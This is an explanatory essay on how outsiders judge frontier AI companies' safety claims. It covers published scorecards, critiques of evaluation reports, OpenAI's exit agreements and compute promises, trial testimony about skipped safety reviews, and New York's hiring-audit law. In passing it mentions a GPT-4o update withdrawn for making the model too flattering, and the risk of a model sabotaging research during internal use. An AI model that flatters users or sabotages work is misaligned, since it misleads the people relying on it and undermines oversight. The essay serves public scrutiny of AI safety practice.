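Outsiders can rarely see a frontier developer's logs, so researchers who compare companies usually score what the companies publish. These scores measure transparency, which differs from practice because a company can work carefully without disclosing it or write at length about careless work.

### Eight promises and 30 yes-or-no questions

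In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the evidence public by the end of 2024.

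The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on models, researching risks to society, and using AI on society's greatest challenges. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

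The researchers divided each commitment into two to seven indicators, using the White House's wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, mentions empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, so it became four indicators. There were 30 indicators, which gave 480 scores for the 16 companies.

The researchers gave a company a 1 if they found a public document of its own showing that it had done what the indicator described. They gave it a 0 if they found no evidence or not enough. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so.

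Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. But this also meant that a company could not lose a point when a leaked document showed it had broken a promise. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

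Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Just over half of the final scores were 1s, so two people assigning 1s at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Even yes-or-no scoring therefore involved a good deal of judgement, which the researchers attribute partly to the commitments' vague wording.

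The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

### What a zero means, and what a one can mean

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. In their summary, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with eleven companies, including Palantir, at zero. In their complete table of scores, Palantir has full marks, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%.

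This score has three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Nvidia, IBM and Meta all got zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public statement, and it would be surprising if none of these three companies restricted access to such valuable files. If every published claim is true, the share of these measures in place across all the companies scored could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

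Some of the silence is justified because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures. Anthropic, for instance, stated that it had an insider risk programme, and knowing that such a programme exists is of little use to a thief. The need for secrecy is therefore a better reason for withholding details than for publishing nothing.

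Some companies may have scored zero only because the commitment did not suit them. A few signatories train few models of their own and so have little to guard. The same mismatch raised scores on watermarking, which averaged 92% largely because companies whose models make no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight companies whose models do make audio or images averaged 84%.

Other points were nearly as easy to get. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues did not assume that members shared information about risks there, and only seven companies got the separate point for sharing it.

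### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence and relies more on its graders' judgement. The Summer 2026 edition of its index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The Institute gathered company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and five of the nine companies replied to its survey.

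Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the areas that the experts knew about. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators within an area. The Institute converted the letters into numbers (maximum 4.3) and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, OpenAI second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another, so the numbers are safer to quote than the letters.

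A company can lose marks for something it would rather have kept quiet, because the experts see news reports. But on most questions about testing and internal procedures, the experts have only the company's account. The Institute has to take official reports as truthful, so its grades depend on the companies' honesty.

### Comparing the companies' answers with other evidence

The Institute publishes the survey replies in full, so readers can compare them with other evidence. The published version appears to contain some mistakes. For example, an answer about Google's Gemini models is listed under OpenAI's name. Anyone quoting a reply should first check it against the Institute's grading sheets.

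**Whistleblowing.** The Institute graded each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies. Google has not, and the source listed for its score is a survey reply. Based on that reply, Google got full marks for protecting employees who go to the media when other channels have failed, while OpenAI got 5 and Anthropic got 0. Google's policy may be as good as its description, but outsiders can't read it to look for faults, as they can with the other two.

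OpenAI's reply shows why the text of a policy matters. The survey asked whether the policy protects employees who take a serious concern outside the company, for example to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI ticked the option for the broadest protection, but its comment mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws and regulations.

Another of OpenAI's answers is believable because it is unflattering. OpenAI ticked four of five kinds of concern that a policy might explicitly cover. The one it left unticked was misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities and discrepancies between its public claims and its internal practices. An employee who knew that a safety report was false would have this kind of concern. The Institute gave OpenAI 2 out of 10 on a similar point, and gave Anthropic, Google and Meta 10 each.

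A company with a good policy against retaliation may still treat its critics badly. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. But at Meta's request, an arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The experts marked Meta down for this. An engineer at Meta who was thinking of speaking publicly would probably notice her case, even though it isn't about AI safety. OpenAI's exit agreements are a closer test of whether a company's promises to its staff match its contracts.

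Counting complaints would be a poor substitute for reading companies' policies. A British judge dismissed a Google sales employee's claim that the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing, so counting that claim would have made Google look worse than the ruling justified. The Institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but employees there may have had either nothing to report or no safe way to report it.

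**Outside testing.** The survey asked about independent testing and defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered yes, but both pay for such testing. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and METR as testers without financial ties, but said METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5, the model in question. OpenAI's reply therefore identifies only the two government institutes as independent testers of that model under the survey's definition. Payment doesn't make a tester's findings wrong, and both companies say it never depends on the results.

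The public also learns about these tests mostly through the companies. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what testers found and has the final say over its wording. OpenAI's testers can publish freely about a released model but need the company's approval to publish results from before its release.

A reply can also make a company look worse than it is. In its reply, Anthropic named only one tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, and one subject, cybersecurity, but its system card shows that the institute also tested the model's alignment.

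OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. The companies were asked only about the longest period, so other testers may have had much less time.

**Internal deployment.** A model can do harm inside a company before its public release, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI said its outside testers finished only after broad internal deployment, while Meta said its testers finished before it. The grading sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

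The Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad deployment rather than after. It made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose practice may have been the same or worse. In discussing the results, it describes OpenAI as the only company to have disclosed the timing, although its grading sheet includes Meta's answer. A company that sees a rival criticised for a frank answer has a reason to leave the question blank next time. Graders could remove that incentive by treating a blank as the least favourable answer.

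Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures on the survey's list, including a live drill and a successful test of withdrawing a model worldwide. OpenAI chose "other", described similar measures in its own words and gave the example of withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Z.ai would score higher on a count of ticks, but OpenAI's example is a public event that readers can look up.

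Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented everything its safety framework required. Even if it did, the framework may not require enough. The Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

### Three rankings

A third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only transparency. It gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. Seven of the companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study. Klyman took a job at Google after the team finalised the scores.

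Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index. The last two columns of the table rank only these eight.

| Company | White House study | AI Safety Index | Place in AI Safety Index | Place in transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.87 | 5 | 6 |
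| xAI | not scored | 0.65 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 0.47 | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.33 | 8 | 7 |

The rankings are broadly similar. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places in the White House study, but only one indicator separates them. DeepSeek moves the most, ranking ahead of Meta for transparency but seventh in the AI Safety Index, where it got a failing grade for risk assessment.

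This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all three teams read many of the same system cards and policies. A false claim in one of those documents could raise a company's score in all three assessments. The top-scoring companies also have more staff to write documents and answer questions.

IBM's results show how much a company's score depends on what the researchers ask. IBM scored 53% in the White House study, behind Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In the transparency index it scored 95, far ahead of the five Forum members that Wan and colleagues included. The White House study gave IBM no points for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding people who report flaws. The transparency index gives much more weight to training data and computing power, which most other companies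 prefer not to discuss. A customer might reasonably trust IBM's 95 when assessing copyright concerns, but would learn little from it about the risk of biological weapons.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the Forum's members want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one, which would explain why all five finished in the middle. If so, their scores reflect how much embarrassment the companies will tolerate more than how they work.

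### Raising a score without changing conduct

A company can raise its score most simply by publishing what it already does. In the White House study, three short statements about model weights would have raised Meta's score from 67% to 77%, level with Google, without any change to its security. False statements would have raised it just as much, because the researchers had no way to inspect Meta's security.

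The transparency index has already produced a large change of this kind. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers relied on public information, and the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The public learned more, for example about the computing power used to train models, but the 21-point rise is not evidence that companies had started to build models differently.

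The average then fell to 41 in 2025, which is also hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, since Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, but tougher indicators might explain much of it. Individual disclosures are easier to compare. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

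In the AI Safety Index, a company can get credit for answering the survey, signing the European Union's code of practice, and reporting to the G7, which are three of the 37 indicators. These acts can lead to better conduct, but a company can do all of them before it changes anything else. Improving the index's benchmark results is harder, because outsiders can run those tests themselves.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers. A small company with careful engineers but no staff to handle reporting would score badly on any of these scorecards.

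### When accurate results do not support the conclusion

A safety report can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its results, even if every number is correct. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that this was a common problem at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies published the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and concluded that their models were safe enough to release, but they usually did not explain what result would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

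OpenAI published the results of four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test close to its limit. On the other three, it matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. That conclusion may have been right, but a reader could just as easily take the scores as evidence that o3 was dangerous.

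The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how well people do on them. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, for which it had not ruled out dangerous capabilities. That does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because it could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

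Stein-Perlman also objected to poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities still turned out to be correct, but its tests had not established it.

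The number of attempts alone can transform a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

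P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.15 and n = 8, this is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 0.73. A company could truthfully publish either 15% or 73%. The higher figure is more relevant to misuse if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer, as is often possible when breaking into a computer. It is less relevant if each failed attempt takes months in a laboratory.

Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored a newer model at 0.24, while METR had scored an older one at 0.51. Anthropic noted in its report that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. A commenter on the critique defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be of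 limited use in a real attack. This argument is plausible, but a company that relies on it should make it in the report, where other experts can challenge it.

Stein-Perlman also admitted to having cherry-picked the examples of bad elicitation. They show that serious errors happen, but not how often.

The critique concerns models from 2025, and some reporting has since improved. According to the Institute's grading sheets, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also described how they had tried to bring out their models' full abilities. Explanations of what counts as dangerous have improved less. The experts found that companies still rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. The Institute also found no mention of an independent review of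 any of the nine companies' own safety evaluations.

A yes-or-no indicator for publishing safety evaluations would not capture any of these problems, because a company would get the same point for a well-argued report as for a page of unexplained scores.

### Why scorecards are still worth having

Despite these weaknesses, scorecards make it harder for a company to get credit for a vague claim. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because they required sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders for finding flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems, so it also got no point. For both decisions, the researchers needed only to set their criteria in advance and read public documents closely.

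Repeated scoring also records how companies' promises change. The Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. A reader who saw only the current frameworks might not know that the promises were once stronger.

Scorecards can also lead companies to make claims that others could later disprove, unlike a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. Meta has now said publicly that outside testers finished before many of its teams began using its model. Z.ai has said it carried out a live emergency drill within the past year. Evidence from a former employee, a regulator or a leaked log could disprove either statement.

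Better labels would make the scores easier to interpret. In the White House study, a 0 can mean that a company has not taken a measure, has not disclosed it or does not need it, and a 1 can mean that the company has made an untested claim. Researchers could record whether they found no evidence, a claim by the company, or confirmation by someone with access. Wang and colleagues have published a justification and references for all 480 scores, so another team could relabel them without starting again. For model weight security, most of the 1s would probably become "claimed by the company".

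## OpenAI's exit agreements and other internal documents that became public

Scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish, but leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal documents that a company meant to keep private. Readers can then compare these with the company's public statements. The documents that OpenAI gave to departing staff are an unusually clear case because executives had signed them. They also affect how to interpret OpenAI's other safety claims, since they restricted some of the people best placed to contradict those claims.

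### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, which is part-ownership of the company. Employees earn it in stages, and the equity they have earned, called "vested" equity, is normally theirs to keep. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff who wanted to turn them into money had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges from time to time.

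*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported on 17 May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that former employees could break the agreement just by acknowledging that the clause existed.

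Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

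On 22 May, Vox published some of the documents. A separation letter signed by Kwon gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity contained the same condition. They also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Altman had signed these papers on 10 April 2023.

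Other documents showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases, it gave them seven days to sign long and complex agreements. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. OpenAI told another that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he couldn't sell it in future tender offers.

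### Which statements the documents contradicted

Altman wrote in his post that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". This was false under the terms staff had worked under, because OpenAI's documents let the company cancel vested equity or block its sale. Only weeks earlier, company representatives had been warning people that their vested equity was not secure. The statement could still be true as a promise about the future, but Altman presented a new policy as if it were the existing one.

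The documents neither confirmed nor disproved the claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. They contained threats to cancel equity but no record of the company doing so. Most former employees gave in, so OpenAI may never have needed to carry out a threat. The claim could be true and still be misleading about how OpenAI treated departing employees.

Altman's claim that he had not known about the provision is harder to judge. He signed papers granting the power to cancel equity, but he may have done so without taking in what they contained. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the condition plainly.

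### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise) from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from these clauses unless they were mutual, and tell them about the change.

An internal document confirmed part of this announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message that OpenAI sent to former employees on 23 May, telling them that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly the next day that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. Under the original terms, he would have risked that equity by admitting that the agreement existed.

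OpenAI told Vox that former employees had been eligible to sell their shares "at the same price regardless of where they work". In June it gave CNBC (2024) a similar assurance about "all eligible" current and former employees. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described documents showing that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI had also excluded people who had joined competitors. The statement to CNBC is technically defensible because those people were not "eligible", but the statement to Vox is much harder to defend.

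OpenAI changed these rules the same month. It gave current and former employees the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part, and said it would not enforce provisions that let it forcibly buy back equity. Current staff kept priority if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the rules for its latest tender offer, which is some evidence that the new policy changed what the company did.

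### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised this effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

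In a later investigation by Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that it had received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute (passages reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

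This evidence is testimony, much of it anonymous, and no usage log or budget is public. The two groups of sources may overlap, so they can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. Kahn's six sources agreed on the main point but disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and one said the problems had existed from the start.

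The wording of the promise is ambiguous. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, though disbanding the team made that reading hard to believe.

The percentages are also shares of different totals. The promise was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the later estimate was a share of the company's compute, which may have grown. If the total had doubled, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. That would be far below 20%, but close to the 5% a year required by the least demanding reading of the promise, if its compute was spread evenly over the period. The testimony makes it likely that OpenAI broke the promise as most readers would have understood it. A record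 of the chip hours the team used would show how large the shortfall was.

### Safety reviews and the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, included sworn testimony about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that was supposed to review models before release.

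Murati testified by video that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to TechYes (2026). She had checked with Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. Her testimony is strong evidence about the conversation, because she took part in it and testified under oath, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI followed its review process. TokenFeed, a news aggregator, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway.

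When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, Altman said he believed so. When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Almost anyone could honestly give both answers, so they don't help much in deciding whether to believe Murati.

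According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted a process that people followed reliably. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

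Other insiders support her account. Hilton told Farrow and Marantz that the incident was "completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about it from an employee who stopped her as she left a meeting. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the incident. McCauley witnessed what Altman told the board but knew of the events in India only second-hand.

Unlike most anonymous sources, witnesses in court face cross-examination and penalties for lying. But lawyers choose the witnesses and the questions. Musk's team called Campbell, and Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that several other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments.

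The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict decided Musk's legal claims, which could fail even if everything said about the safety board was true. Musk also helped OpenAI by acknowledging in his testimony that he had once supported creating a for-profit entity, but this concerned the company's structure rather than its safety work.

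### Weighing what insiders say

Insiders can describe things that no document records, such as why a team skipped a test or what a manager said in conversation. They can also misremember, see only part of what happened, or hold a grudge.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the policy that OpenAI cited when critics accused it of breaking California's law. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing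 as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply could both be accurate, because a company can keep improving its safeguards while the danger from its models grows faster. Both statements are too general for a single record to refute. "The culture is broken" is a judgement about a whole organisation, and someone who shares it could still think that all 12 safety reports were accurate.

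Resentment does not seem to explain his criticism well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) recounts that some online critics wanted people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That would be useful, but the bias could go either way. Someone who still holds shares loses money if criticism hurts the company, while someone who has sold them can be frank without that risk.

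Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to avoid signing the exit agreement. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong. He told Fortune (2024) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to have been "consolidating power" since November 2023, but admitted that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. His account of how the company treated safety researchers deserves more weight than his impression of what its executives were doing.

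Agreement between insiders is weaker evidence when they have shared information. In autumn 2023, Sutskever sent other board members about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, with his own explanations. He alleged that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about safety procedures. Farrow and Marantz report that Murati had supplied some of the material, so Sutskever's memos and her 2026 testimony partly come from the same person. Altman attributed the criticism to his own tendency to avoid conflict.

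### Hearing nothing from people who cannot speak

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. Either the agreements or a lack of evidence could explain this. A promise not to criticise the company is separate from a duty of confidentiality, so removing the first does not free a former employee to describe an unpublished test.

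A simple calculation shows how much such contracts can matter. Suppose ten former employees would know if a company had skipped its safety tests. Each has a 20% chance of saying so publicly if free to speak, and a 2% chance if a contract forbids it. If the company did skip the tests, and the ten decide independently, the chance that none of them speaks is:

free to speak: 0.80^10 = 0.11

under contract: 0.98^10 = 0.82

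A reader who sees a 50% chance that a company has done something worth criticising, and assumes that nobody would make a false accusation, should lower that estimate to about 10% if ten people who are free to speak say nothing. If contracts restrict what all ten can say, the estimate should fall only to about 45%. The lack of public criticism from OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 was therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

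Dismissals can also discourage staff from reporting dangers, even where the law protects whistleblowers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the departure of three alignment and safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had not explained what kind of information was involved. Other staff may have learned to keep quiet if it was evidence of a danger, but they may feel no less free to report one if it was a technical secret with no bearing on safety. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between these dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

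### Why leaks cannot give a rate of false claims

One authentic document can refute a specific claim, as the incorporation papers did with Altman's description of vested equity. It is much harder to use such documents to show how often companies make false claims, because people do not leak them at random.

Suppose two companies each make 100 public claims about safety. At the first, 10 claims are false, and each has a 30% chance of being exposed because the company has unhappy staff or faces a lawsuit. At the second, 30 are false, but each has only a 5% chance of being exposed. On average, the public learns of 3 false claims at the first company and 1.5 at the second, so the first looks twice as dishonest even though it made a third as many false claims.

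OpenAI's internal conduct was likely to be exposed because the company has had a boardroom crisis, a lawsuit from a wealthy co-founder and many former employees willing to talk to reporters. None of this shows whether OpenAI makes false claims more or less often than its competitors. A company whose staff are loyal, well paid or afraid could have a worse record that has not become public.

Scandals are also more likely to leak than evidence that a company kept its promises. An employee who finds that the company ran every test it promised has little reason to send the log to a journalist, who would have little reason to publish it. Even a large collection of genuine documents can mislead if someone assembled it to make a case. Sutskever and like-minded colleagues chose the messages in his memos when he already doubted that Altman should run the company. The messages show what people wrote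 on those occasions, but not how Altman usually behaved.

Some documents record ideas that a company never carried out. Drawing partly on documents written at the time, Farrow and Marantz describe an OpenAI plan to make countries compete to fund the company. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman has since said he was not serious. A leaked slide about the plan would show only that executives considered it. The exit letters are different because OpenAI sent them to people and asked them to sign.

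Official records can also conflict with private ones. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit arm, board member Holden Karnofsky objected. Notes from the time record that he voted against the plan, while the official minutes record that he abstained. OpenAI gave Farrow and Marantz the minutes and said that several employees remembered an abstention. The minutes are internal documents, but they are also the company's own account of the vote, so they cannot settle the dispute over how Karnofsky voted.

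To estimate how often companies' safety claims are false, someone would have to check a random sample of them against internal records, including claims that nobody has complained about.

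## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for bias and publish the results. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and an employer that decides it does not does not have to report anything. Researchers therefore have no list of the companies that should have published results, which they would need to check a random sample of companies' claims.

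### What employers must do

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) is a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, in a job advertisement, by post or email, or on its website.

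Auditors do not count as independent if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, helped to develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. Employers still choose and pay their auditors. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

### What an impact ratio measures

The audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

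women's selection rate = 40 / 100 = 0.40

men's selection rate = 50 / 100 = 0.50

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. The tool in the example just passes, but if it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

The calculation leaves out anyone whose sex or race the employer does not know. Suppose the tool also assessed 20 women who did not state their sex. If it rejected all 20, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120, and the ratio would be 1.00.

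Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where an audit gave the number of people with missing data, they calculated how low each ratio could fall if all of those people belonged to the group in question. In that worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that those people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

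Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top ten, eight men and two women. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 1.00, while the ratio at the employer's cut-off would be 0.25.

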